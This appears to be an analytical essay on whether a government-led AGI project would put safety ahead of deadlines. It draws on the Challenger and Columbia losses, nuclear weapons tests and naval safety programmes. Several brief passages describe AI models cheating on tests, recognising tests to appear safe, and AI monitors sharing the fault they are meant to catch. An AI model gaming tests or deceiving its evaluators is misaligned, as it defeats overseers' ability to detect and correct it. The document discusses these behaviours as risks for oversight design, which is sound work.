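According to Vaughan, three things kept the process going. The working group built up a shared belief, one decision at a time, that the damage was tolerable. Tight budgets and schedules made compromise seem normal to engineers as well as managers. One booster manager told her that he spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on eroded O-rings, because only the parachute failures cost money, by letting boosters sink. She calls the third cause "structural secrecy", meaning that the layers of an organisation can hide how serious a problem is even when nobody conceals it. NASA reviewed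 every launch at four levels. People at the lowest level argued all day over thick packages of charts, while those at the highest saw two pages for ten minutes.

In the simple form of the argument from mission, an official weighs a warning against a career and chooses the career. In Vaughan's version, the official never faces that choice, because the organisation has already taught its staff to regard the warning as routine. The same could happen in an AGI project if each new model cheated on some of its tests, the researchers patched the behaviour, and the patched model then worked well enough to use. After several rounds, everyone would expect some cheating.

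The remedies differ too. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an emergency channel for reporting dangerous capabilities, modelled on CRITIC, the system that has carried urgent intelligence to the president since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. A fast channel would have helped NASA if the main problem was that senior officials did not know of the engineers' objections. But it would have done little in the preceding years, when the engineers themselves agreed that the O-rings were safe enough.

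Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a separate team to estimate the risk at each checkpoint, and thresholds set in advance at which work must stop. These measures address the problem Vaughan describes more directly, though NASA had something similar. After severe O-ring damage in 1985, it placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters. The project manager waived the constraint before every remaining flight that year, each time after the extra review the rules required.

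An organisation under pressure can still stop for a problem it recognises, so haste alone probably does not explain the Challenger launch. NASA had postponed that launch three times and the previous shuttle's seven times, and the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier obtained a two-month delay. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who objected most strongly, complained to Vaughan that her theory made the participants "sound like puppets". His own conduct supports him, since he objected despite having the same training and employer as colleagues who favoured the launch.

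The pattern appeared again in 2003, when NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after years of treating foam strikes as normal. The agency had repeated its mistake despite a presidential inquiry, which supports the theory. But the case is not an independent test, because Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter of the official report, according to the NASA volume *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). Researchers also study both cases because they ended in disaster. The cases can show how an agency comes to ignore a warning, but not how often agencies under similar pressure make the right decision.

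### The argument from blame

Defenders of state control think that officials, contrary to what critics claim, have more to fear from a disaster than from a delay. A late project embarrasses an official, but a disaster brings hearings, an inquiry and probably the end of a career. Defenders therefore expect officials to insist on signatures and reviews, and to stop when in doubt.

Wilson's work also supports this view. The blog post *Wilson on Bureaucracy Belated Review* (2013) quotes a passage saying that school managers can lose their jobs if somebody punishes students, assigns a controversial textbook or is rude to parents. The need to avoid these things constrains how a school does its work, and is separate from its goal of teaching children. A safety rule is also a constraint. According to *Unraveling Red Tape*, Barzelay's review of Wilson's book, Wilson describes public managers with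 a weak or missing sense of mission and a set of constraints "that seems always to grow, never to shrink". Such managers would be unlikely to rush.

The blogger suspects that Wilson would write differently today, because police and teachers are now judged more on crime rates and exam results. If so, constraints have somewhat less influence once somebody measures progress towards the goal. In AI, developers and governments follow capabilities closely through public tests. An AGI project would surely follow its rival's capabilities too, but it would have no equally trusted measure of alignment.

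How far blame favours caution depends on how likely a disaster is, how likely the official is to be blamed for it, and how much that blame would hurt compared with a delay. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a warning is real, and a 50 per cent chance of taking the blame if it is. The expected blame for going ahead is then one-fortieth of the blame for a disaster, so delay is the better career choice only if being blamed for a disaster would hurt the official more than 40 times as much as a delay. These numbers are invented, but the ratio could easily be that high for a crash that kills a crew.

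Two things weaken the fear of blame in an AGI project. Normalization lowers officials' estimate of the chance of disaster, because each warning that comes to nothing makes the next one seem less likely to be real. Their chance of being blamed falls if responsibility is spread over many people, and it might be close to zero for the worst disasters, since a catastrophe that ended government would leave nobody to hold an inquiry. Officials would still fear for their own lives, but so would a company's staff. Fear of blame therefore protects better against an embarrassing accident than against the kind of disaster that worries alignment researchers most.

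Defenders' second argument concerns procurement, the process by which a government buys equipment. Any one of the lawyers, budget officials, testers and congressional committees involved can delay a weapon. Wilson himself wanted to deregulate government because, as Barzelay quotes him, he thought detailed rules were rarely compatible with energy and initiative. A government that took his advice would have a more vigorous AGI project with fewer people able to stop it.

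NASA's experience suggests that the number of reviews matters less than what the reviewers know, and that ten officials who rely on the same two-page summary provide little more protection than one. NASA's four-level launch review was open to all and adversarial by design, but it repeatedly approved flights with damaged O-rings. Outside safety inspectors came rarely and learned of a problem only if NASA's engineers had already called it serious.

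Political funders can push an agency to hurry even though, as defenders also point out, it has no investors to satisfy and need not release a product before its money runs out or its competitors take its customers. Vaughan describes how the White House and Congress cut the shuttle's budget and made efficiency the measure of success, after which NASA sped up its launches to keep its funding. A generously funded AGI project would escape that pressure for as long as its funding did not depend on visible progress.

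### Weapons that commanders cannot control

A third argument for caution is that soldiers want weapons they can control. A weapon that fires without orders, or does not follow them, endangers the people who use it. An armed service therefore has a stronger reason than most companies to insist on control, and it will keep using the system long after the sale.

Aguirre adds that governments have "strong experience in building controllable and secure systems". He would like them to apply it to AI through a public programme that includes security features built into chips and mathematical proofs that a system has a working off-switch. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, which he thinks could be safer than a project led by large technology firms or by a single state.

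Aguirre makes his claim while arguing against racing to AGI, and he doubts that anyone could control the result. Engineers design a missile part by part to a specification, but AI developers, as he puts it, grow their systems. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system scores well, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will behave. A defence department's experience should help it secure such a system with guarded buildings, access rules and secure computers. It is less clear that any of that experience would help it shape the system's aims.

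A commander's distrust also depends on seeing a fault. An unreliable missile misses in trials, and the service sends it back. A capable AI system with unintended aims might pass every trial, because it could recognise a test and behave as its testers wanted. Hastings-Woodhouse lists deception among the signs that would suggest alignment is hard, and wants a project to track it from the start. Without evidence of deception, a commander would see an obedient system that outperformed all the others, and would have good military reasons to want more of it.

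"Control" may also mean different things to soldiers and to alignment researchers. Aguirre observes that ChatGPT refuses to help make a poison even when an OpenAI employee asks. In a narrow sense it is out of control, though OpenAI intended the refusal. A commander might regard such refusals as a defect. In the debate at Harvard, some participants objected to giving technology companies any veto over how the armed forces use AI, arguing that makers of rifles and artillery have none (Belfer Center). Removing refusals would make a system more obedient in the short run, but its overseers still would not know whether it would obey once it was more capable than they were.

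Much of the military's caution comes from its role as a buyer. A buyer can reject a product and leave the seller to bear most of the delay, but an agency that built its own AGI would have to reject its own work and bear the delay itself. Buyers are also sometimes less cautious than sellers. In the teleconference before the Challenger launch, engineers at the seller, Morton Thiokol, wanted to wait, and the customer, NASA, pressed the company to go ahead.

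Governments also set up crash programmes to get past the usual obstacles. The DX rating that the U.S.-China Commission recommended would serve that purpose, and the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy created a "Barrier Removal Board". These obstacles cause a good deal of pointless delay, so removing them is not reckless in itself. But anyone who defends the agencies by citing these obstacles as safeguards cannot assume that they would remain in place during a race.

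### When each argument should hold

The political scientist Scott Sagan set two theories of dangerous technology against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Normal accident theory comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. It holds that serious accidents are unavoidable, though perhaps rare, in systems that combine two features. One is complexity, which lets small faults interact in ways that nobody foresaw. The other is tight coupling, which means that each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. High reliability theory comes mainly from researchers at Berkeley who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found organisations that handled dangerous work with very few accidents. The two schools disagree on four main points:

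| | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Leaders can put safety first and pay for it | Safety always competes with other goals |
| Backups | Overlapping checks make up for unreliable parts | Extra checks add complexity and encourage risk-taking |
| Authority | Well-trained staff on the spot can act at once | Complexity calls for local decisions and tight coupling for central ones, and no organisation can fully provide both |
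| Learning | Trial and error and simulation make the work safer | Unclear causes, blame and secrecy distort the lessons |

Sagan compared these claims with the record of American nuclear weapons and was surprised to find that normal accident theory fit the record better. His evidence comes from security agencies, so it is more relevant here than the evidence from NASA.

High reliability depends on conditions like those on an aircraft carrier, where the crew lands aircraft thousands of times, sees every mistake within seconds, and lets quite junior sailors call off a landing. A security agency that ran mature AI systems in this way, with frequent use and quick feedback, could well be as careful as its defenders expect. Fear of blame would help, because failures would be visible and an inquiry could trace them to someone.

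Training an AGI would offer few of these conditions. A project would do a few very large training runs, each different from the last, and might not notice a fault in the system's aims for months. It could practise on weaker models, but not on an irreversible loss of control. Backups might also fail together. If the project used AI systems to monitor others and had trained them all in similar ways, the monitors could share the fault they were supposed to catch.

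How tightly coupled a project is depends partly on choice. Developers can halt a training run, save the model and resume months later, but nobody can pause a rocket after ignition, so an AGI project starts out more loosely coupled than the shuttle. It would lose that advantage if a close rival made every pause seem too risky, or if AI systems took over so much of the research that people could no longer follow it. The argument from blame should therefore fit a project while it has a comfortable lead and outside reviewers who can refuse approval, and the argument from mission should fit it once the lead has shrunk and the president has set a deadline.

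A government could improve the odds by giving technical staff the power to stop a run, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. That would formally meet high reliability theory's condition on authority, but staff would also have to believe they could use the power. Vaughan reports that after the Challenger disaster, an engineer told investigators he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, but that he was not "of that grade structure".

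## What past weapons programmes did when safety and schedule conflicted

The American nuclear weapons programme is the closest precedent for a security agency building something that might endanger everyone. The army, and later a civilian commission that supplied the armed services, did the work in secret and usually with a rival in mind. The government has since declassified enough records to show, in several cases, who could stop the work, who could waive a safety limit and what happened to people who objected. It is much harder to find out how much of the budget went to safety.

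### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller told colleagues in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. He thought the explosion would be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. If that released enough energy to fuse neighbouring nuclei, the reaction would spread round the world. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) quotes Compton's recollection that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

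Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, checked the idea immediately. He told Horgan, in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, that he had found it "incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), Compton and Oppenheimer had meanwhile decided that only further experiments could confirm the answer. Nobody did those experiments before Trinity, the first bomb test, on 16 July 1945, so the physicists went ahead without any measurement of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

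Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the fullest surviving calculation in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, the year after the test. They compared the rate at which fusion would heat the air with the rate at which the hot air would lose energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction dies out as long as the ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, stays above 1. Lacking measurements, they deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming, for example, that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse.

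Even so, the safety factor stayed above 1, though it fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. That margin would be thin if a bomb could heat air that much, but Wiescher and Langanke estimate that the air actually reached a few million degrees. Konopinski and his co-authors thought the reaction would need a ball of air at least 57 metres in radius at the higher temperature. Heating that much air to that temperature would take roughly the energy released by completely splitting 1,500 tonnes of plutonium, and the Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report as saying that the reaction would take bombs that "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration".

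In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory finally made the measurements and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly what the measurements were for.

Ord does not dispute the physics, but he objects that wartime secrecy ruled out external review and that the scientists had a motive to find the bomb safe because they wanted one for their country. He would have had one group argue against the test and another repeat the analysis independently. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* replies that some of the best physicists alive did the calculations and checked each other's work, and that Bethe was completely certain of the result. Both points can be true. The scientists took the worst risk seriously and got the right answer, but nobody outside the project could have noticed if they had got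 it wrong.

It is also unclear who would have called off the test. Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have abandoned the bomb if the odds of catastrophe had been worse than about three in a million. That would have been a safety limit set in advance, but no known calculation from the time gives such a probability. By 1945, General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, and Oppenheimer controlled the test, not Compton. Some doubt lasted until the test itself, when James Conant, one of the senior officials watching, saw the flash and thought for an instant that the air had caught fire.

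### The Trinity test and its fallout

Fallout was a more ordinary danger, and guarding against it conflicted more clearly with the schedule. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether he had an atomic bomb. Groves therefore ordered the test for 16 July and would not move it, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021), a history by a member of the Los Alamos staff.

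Rain fell in the night before the Trinity test. Firing the bomb in a storm would have brought concentrated radioactive debris down on people below, so Groves and Oppenheimer postponed the test from 4:00 to 5:30, when the forecaster called the weather "possible but not ideal". The delay made the test harder to keep secret because more people would be awake to see the flash, but Truman still got the news in time for the Potsdam conference.

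Two days earlier the project's doctors had set 75 roentgens over two weeks as the most radiation a person should receive. An American nuclear worker may now receive about 5 in a year. The doctors set the level for evacuating civilians at 15 roentgens an hour, which a note from the time describes as "raised". Only Joseph Hoffman, who led the monitors outside the test site, could order an evacuation. He had 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles standing by.

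Three hours after the explosion, one monitor measured 20 roentgens an hour in a canyon about 20 miles away. Hoffman measured 15 elsewhere. He ordered no evacuation because he believed nobody lived where the readings were high. The next day the doctors found a couple and their young grandson, the Ratliffs, living about a mile from the canyon. The doctors decided not to move the family and later estimated their dose at 49 roentgens over six weeks.

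Carr considers the test impressively safe, given how little anyone knew about radiation and how little time they had. Louis Hempelmann, the doctor in charge of radiological safety, said decades later, "We were just damn lucky." His health group could set limits but had no power to enforce them. In the months after the test, it asked visitors to stay out of the crater, but the visits continued, and some scientists brought their children.

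### When the rival dropped out

Many of the scientists had joined the project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany had given up on a full-scale programme in 1942. When this became clear to the Allies towards the end of 1944, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, asked to leave. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

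*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's memoir, gives the reasons he heard from colleagues for staying. Some wanted to see whether the theory was right. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier of allegations that he was spying for the Soviet Union. Rotblat used the dates in it to disprove the allegations, and the chief conceded that the dossier was worthless. He still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Because of this cover story, colleagues who shared his doubts would not have learned that anyone had acted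 on them.

Rotblat objected to the purpose of the bomb, not to a hazard in building it, so his case is weak evidence of how the project would have treated a safety complaint. It is better evidence that a race can continue after the rival drops out. The project had other reasons to continue. Japan was still fighting, and Rotblat recalled Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this down some forty years later, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge. The work did not slow down when Germany surrendered in May 1945. If an AGI project learned that its Chinese competitor had stalled, its leaders might likewise find another reason to hurry instead of spending the extra time on alignment.

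### Castle Bravo

By 1954 the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and the United States was in a real arms race with it. On 1 March that year, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Shrimp at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, Castle Bravo, released as much energy as 15 million tons (megatons) of TNT. Pierce (2024), in *It's the 70th Anniversary of the Castle Bravo Nuclear Test*, quotes the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, as saying that the planners had expected six megatons, while Ord says they predicted five.

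The mistake was about the lithium in the bomb's fuel, lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, or heavy hydrogen. Natural lithium has two isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus breaks into helium and tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, and the tritium then fuses with the deuterium. The designers counted on this reaction and expected lithium-7, which made up more than half the lithium in the bomb, to contribute almost nothing.

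But a fast enough neutron breaks the supposedly inert lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The tritium was extra fuel, so more fusion followed. This produced more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel. According to Ord, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

Radioactive debris from the Castle Bravo test fell over 7,000 square miles, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. On Rongelap, an atoll about 110 miles away, it looked like snow, and children played in it. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* recounts that the United States evacuated more than 230 people from three atolls, 28 of them American servicemen, and that Rongelap became uninhabitable. Fallout also sickened the 23 crew members of the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. The National Security Archive's *60th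 Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes worldwide outrage and pressure to ban nuclear tests.

Before the shot, the task force's officers reviewed the weather and the radiation forecast to decide whether it was safe to go ahead. Six hours beforehand, they judged the winds satisfactory for the first 18 hours after the shot, though they expected them to worsen later. But where fallout lands also depends on the size of the cloud, which depends on the yield. The designers had got the yield badly wrong, and the review could not catch the error because it relied on their estimate.

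The task force enlarged the area that ships had to avoid and continued the test series. Less than four weeks later it fired Castle Romeo. The designers had originally expected that bomb to yield about 4 megatons, but it yielded 11.

Ord uses Bravo to question the ignition calculation, because the same laboratory made a serious mistake about a fusion reaction nine years after Trinity, when it knew more and had taken longer over the work. The comparison is weak in one respect. Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield, so they could err in either direction, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues were trying to show that a reaction could not spread even on exaggerated assumptions, which left them far more room for error. But such a bound covers only the reactions that somebody has thought of. The mistake at Bravo was overlooking a reaction, and the 1946 report ends by calling further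 work "highly desirable".

### The one-point safety standard

Once weapons were in service, the armed forces had to handle them for decades and followed some very strict safety rules. A nuclear warhead contains ordinary explosive, which has to squeeze the core evenly from all sides to start a full nuclear explosion. In a crash or a fire, the explosive might go off at only one point. A warhead is "one-point safe" if the chance that this produces a nuclear yield above four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT is at most one in a million.

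In 1968 the Defense Department added limits on the chance of accidental nuclear detonation from causes such as electrical faults. The chance had to be below one in a billion over a warhead's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in each accident. The United States had about 30,000 warheads at the time, so the first limit allowed roughly a 1 in 33,000 chance of such a detonation over the life of the stockpile.

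The weapons laboratories took one-point safety seriously enough to ask for an exception to a halt in nuclear testing. After the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, Los Alamos began to doubt whether some warheads already in service met the standard. President Eisenhower allowed a few dozen tiny experiments, each with far too little nuclear yield to count as a bomb. This is a good example of a security institution raising a safety problem that was inconvenient for its political superiors.

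However, nobody can confirm a one-in-a-million chance by waiting for accidents. The Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. In two of the worst, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968, the ordinary explosive went off and scattered plutonium. Even if it had gone off in all 32 accidents without a nuclear yield, that would show only that the chance of a yield was probably below about one in ten. The rest of the assurance comes from physics and computer models. In the late 1980s, faster computers let the laboratories simulate detonations in three dimensions. The laboratories found that the W79 artillery shell was less safe than they had thought, and the army had to have it modified.

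### Locks and safety devices

Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, talk about the "always/never" problem. A weapon must always work when the president orders it and never work otherwise. Every lock or safety switch makes an accidental or unauthorized detonation less likely, but also makes the weapon slightly less likely to work when ordered. In the 1960s, for example, the Navy discovered that a safety device in its W47 submarine warheads could jam, which would have turned a large share of them into duds.

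The armed services generally cared more about ensuring that nuclear weapons would always work when ordered than about preventing accidental or unauthorized use. In 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft with little more than a single guard to stop anyone using them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for the weapons in Europe, over objections from officers who thought codes would cause delay or fail in a crisis. The Navy's submarine missiles had no such locks during the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that Strategic Air Command set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would slow down a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

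Commanders' objection to the locks complicates the argument that they insist on weapons they can control. The locks were meant to give the president more control, and commanders saw them as a threat to their own. They might also object to an AGI that the White House could reliably shut down.

The US military was also slow to adopt devices that prevent nuclear weapons accidents. In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser describes how Sandia's engineers spent years trying to persuade the services to modify or retire older weapons. Glenn Fowler, a Sandia executive, formally warned the government about these weapons in 1974. Bombers on alert continued to carry the SRAM, a nuclear missile without the newest protections, until 1990. In 1980, a B-52 loaded with SRAMs burned for hours on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from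 the missiles.

Fowler kept his job, and the engineers eventually got most of what they wanted. They had the backing of a permanent institution that was legally responsible for designing warheads. But they could not order the Air Force to take a weapon off its aircraft. For sixteen years after Fowler's letter, the services could accept the engineers' analysis and still put off acting on it.

### The Trident II warhead

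In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the safety of nuclear weapons. Their most awkward finding concerned the W88, the warhead for the Navy's new Trident II missile. The missile's designers had arranged the warheads around the third-stage motor to save space. The motor's propellant could detonate, and that might set off the conventional explosive in the warheads. The panel worried that an accident while a crane was loading a missile could scatter plutonium near a port or, at worst, cause some nuclear yield.

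Insensitive high explosive is safer than conventional explosive because it is very hard to set off by fire or impact, but it has only about two-thirds as much energy for its weight, so a warhead that uses it is bigger and heavier. In the 1980s the Navy chose the conventional explosive because it wanted its missile to carry a full load of powerful warheads over a long range. In the same decade, the Air Force chose the insensitive explosive for the W87, the warhead of its MX missile.

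The Navy argued that the extra safety would have mattered less at sea, because a submarine's missiles spend most of their lives sealed in their tubes, while bombs on aircraft can crash or burn on a runway. Drell and his colleagues thought the original choice had given too much weight to military performance, and asked the government to reconsider it. The W88 stayed in service, and when the Energy Department refurbished it three decades later, the department installed new conventional explosive.

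No deadline forced this decision. The Navy could have accepted a somewhat shorter range or fewer warheads and still deterred the Soviet Union, so its choice showed how much performance it would give up for safety in peacetime. The corresponding choice for an AGI project would be between a highly capable system and a slightly weaker one that was easier to oversee.

### Rickover's reactors

The same navy has one of the best safety records in any dangerous technology. Captain, later Admiral, Hyman Rickover ran its nuclear propulsion programme from the late 1940s until 1982. He was in a hurry, and the first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, went to sea in January 1955, during some of the tensest years of the Cold War. By 2003 the Navy had accumulated more than 5,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If accidents happen at random, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about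 one per 1,700 reactor-years.

Rickover's office, Naval Reactors, was responsible for a reactor from design to disposal. It trained the crews and put its own representatives in the shipyards, with the power to stop work. Rickover interviewed officers himself before they could join the programme, and captains wrote to him directly about problems. He was also willing to give up performance. The second nuclear submarine, USS Seawolf, had a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which promised greater efficiency. After the reactor leaked, Rickover replaced it with a water-cooled one and abandoned sodium for the fleet.

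Rickover owed his independence to holding posts in both the Navy and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. An admiral who wanted to overrule him on safety had to contend with a second agency. When the Navy twice passed him over for promotion, which would have ended his career, Congress intervened and he became an admiral. In 1982 President Reagan made the arrangement a rule by giving the head of Naval Reactors superiors in two departments and an eight-year term. Few officers can expect to stay in a post that long, so they often move on before their shortcuts have consequences for them.

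The Soviet navy is a useful comparison with the US Navy because both were racing to build nuclear submarines based on the same physics. It rushed its first nuclear missile submarine, K-19, into service, and in 1961 the reactor lost its cooling and several of the crew received fatal doses of radiation. Other reactor accidents killed sailors on K-27 in 1968 and at a refuelling dock in 1985. The difference between the two navies' reactor safety records is hard to explain by technology alone.

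### USS Thresher and SUBSAFE

Rickover's rules covered only the submarine's reactor. On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher sank during a deep dive off Cape Cod with 129 people on board. Investigators concluded that a pipe had probably burst and sprayed seawater over electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks to surface, but ice seems to have blocked the air lines.

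The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent were below standard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that if the rest were similar, more than 400 joints were defective. The shipyard put the schedule ahead of these results, stopped testing and let the submarine sail.

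Within months the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme with the narrow aim of keeping water out of a submarine and letting it surface if water gets in. Every part that matters for this needs written proof of its material, manufacture and testing. A submarine without a SUBSAFE certificate may not dive to its full depth. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson describes how the Navy divides authority over these decisions. The manager responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among options that a separate engineering authority has approved, and cannot grant a waiver alone. A third office audits both the manager and the engineering authority.

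Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, about one every three years. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which had no SUBSAFE certificate because the Navy had put off part of the required work so the submarine could return to sea sooner. At the old rate it would have lost about twenty. Some of the improvement must come from better submarines, since the early ones were primitive. But in 2005 USS San Francisco hit an underwater mountain at high speed and still reached the surface, with one sailor killed.

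SUBSAFE has also failed to catch falsified evidence. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls, affecting more than 240 batches. The Navy's auditors examined the paperwork throughout that period without noticing. A rule that requires evidence of safety protects people only to the extent that the evidence is accurate. This would be a serious problem for an AGI project if its AI system could learn to pass safety tests without being safe.

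The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 presented both naval programmes as models for NASA. It found that NASA's safety requirements were easier to waive than theirs, and that Naval Reactors had taught the lessons of the Challenger disaster to more than 5,000 of its people.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Pressure | Who could stop or refuse | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
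| Ignition of the atmosphere | War | The project's own leaders | Experiments, until after the test |
| Trinity fallout | A summit | Groves; one monitor could order an evacuation | Ninety minutes and some secrecy |
| Castle Bravo | Cold War | The task force's leaders | Nothing; the series continued |
| Trident II warhead | Little | The Navy | The safer explosive |
| Naval Reactors | Cold War | An office with superiors in two departments | Performance |
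| SUBSAFE | Demand for submarines at sea | Separate engineering and audit offices | The sailing date |

Safety usually held when people outside the programme manager's control could refuse approval, but when doctors and engineers could only advise, as at Trinity and Sandia, the people responsible for the weapon often went ahead despite their advice. This difference in authority fits the cases better than deadlines alone, since the Navy had time to spare when it chose the explosive for Trident II and Rickover had very little when he built the Nautilus.

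However, agencies rarely volunteer to limit themselves by creating independent authority. Rickover owed much of his to Congress, and Congress and the president imposed the locks on weapons in Europe. The Navy created SUBSAFE after the loss of the Thresher, which nobody could hide. In 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A Sandia engineer later credited a single switch with preventing one of them from detonating, but his analysis stayed secret for decades and prompted no reform as swift as SUBSAFE. The Bravo test became a scandal partly because a fishing boat returned to port with evidence of the fallout.

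On balance, these cases support the critics. When safety conflicted with a deadline or a capability that mattered to the mission, the programmes usually put the mission first unless an outsider had given someone the authority to refuse. Sagan's study of nuclear command, discussed earlier, found a similar tendency. But the cases rule out the strongest form of the criticism, since the best safety organisations among them belonged to the armed forces, and wartime physicists took seriously the possibility of destroying the world. Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE are precedents for the proposals to give technical staff the authority to stop a national AGI project.

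This evidence comes from a handful of cases in one country, and many of the same people and laboratories appear in several of them. Historians also know most about programmes that the government has chosen to declassify. If the physicists had been wrong to think the bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, nobody would be here to study their mistake, so the world's survival is little evidence of how careful they were. Ord treats the history of the bomb as a source of hints about dangers, and warns against expecting other technologies to develop in the same way.

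The differences between weapons technology and AI matter most for the successful cases. The Navy had sixteen lost submarines to learn from, and its engineers could list every pipe that had to withstand sea pressure. Konopinski could put an upper limit on a reaction that nobody had measured because he understood the electrical force that keeps nuclei apart. Alignment researchers have no comparable limit on what a trained system might do, and they cannot yet identify which parts of a model would need to be certified.

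## How secrecy affects scientific review

The physicists who calculated that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere checked each other's work, but nobody outside the project could check it. Critics of a security-led AGI project expect alignment research to have the same problem. Secret projects have reviewers, some of whom have been very good, but secrecy limits how many there are, who can become one and how much each can see.

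### What classification does to a field

A researcher needs a security clearance to read classified work, and getting one takes months. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports that the latest average wait in the defence industry is 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and 197 for a Secret one. In March, its *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 and 156 days but excluded the slowest tenth of cases, so the difference doesn't prove that waits have grown.

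Background investigations have become much faster. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts them at 60 days, down from 157, for the fastest 90 per cent of cases in the group that includes Top Secret. More than half of the average wait for a Top Secret clearance now comes after the investigation, while officials review the findings. The Council, which oversees government vetting, estimates that about 80 per cent of the people it covers can start work on a preliminary decision, but only about half of the agencies supplied data, and many of these jobs involve no secrets.

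An eight-month wait for clearance is a serious obstacle to calling in an outside expert, though it is tolerable for someone joining a project for years. In Aschenbrenner's example, leaders with ambiguous alignment results consider delaying a training run by three months. An expert who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the day those results came in would, on average, receive it five months after the delay ended. A project could clear a pool of reviewers in advance, but it would have to guess which skills it would need.

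Many of the best potential reviewers could not join a classified project, because the United States gives clearances only to its own citizens, with rare exceptions. The nearest public measure of this loss comes from MacroPolo, a think tank that studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth of researchers working in the United States, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. These figures are four years old and show where people studied, not their citizenship. Some of those who studied abroad have since become Americans, so the share a classified project would have to turn away is uncertain, though probably large.

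Compartmentalization limits what even cleared staff can see. An AGI project would have good security reasons to keep its training methods from the people who test the models, since each extra person who knows a method could leak it. But a tester who finds a model behaving strangely can't trace the cause without knowing what data the model was trained on and what changed since the last version.

At the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, this separation can leave people unaware of other teams working on the same problem. Dickie George belonged to one of several NSA teams that evaluated a new cipher in the 1970s. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) reports that when he reconstructed the story from documents more than thirty years later, he discovered teams he had never heard of. The teams' notes did not always agree. Working apart keeps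 teams from copying each other's mistakes, but somebody has to compare their conclusions.

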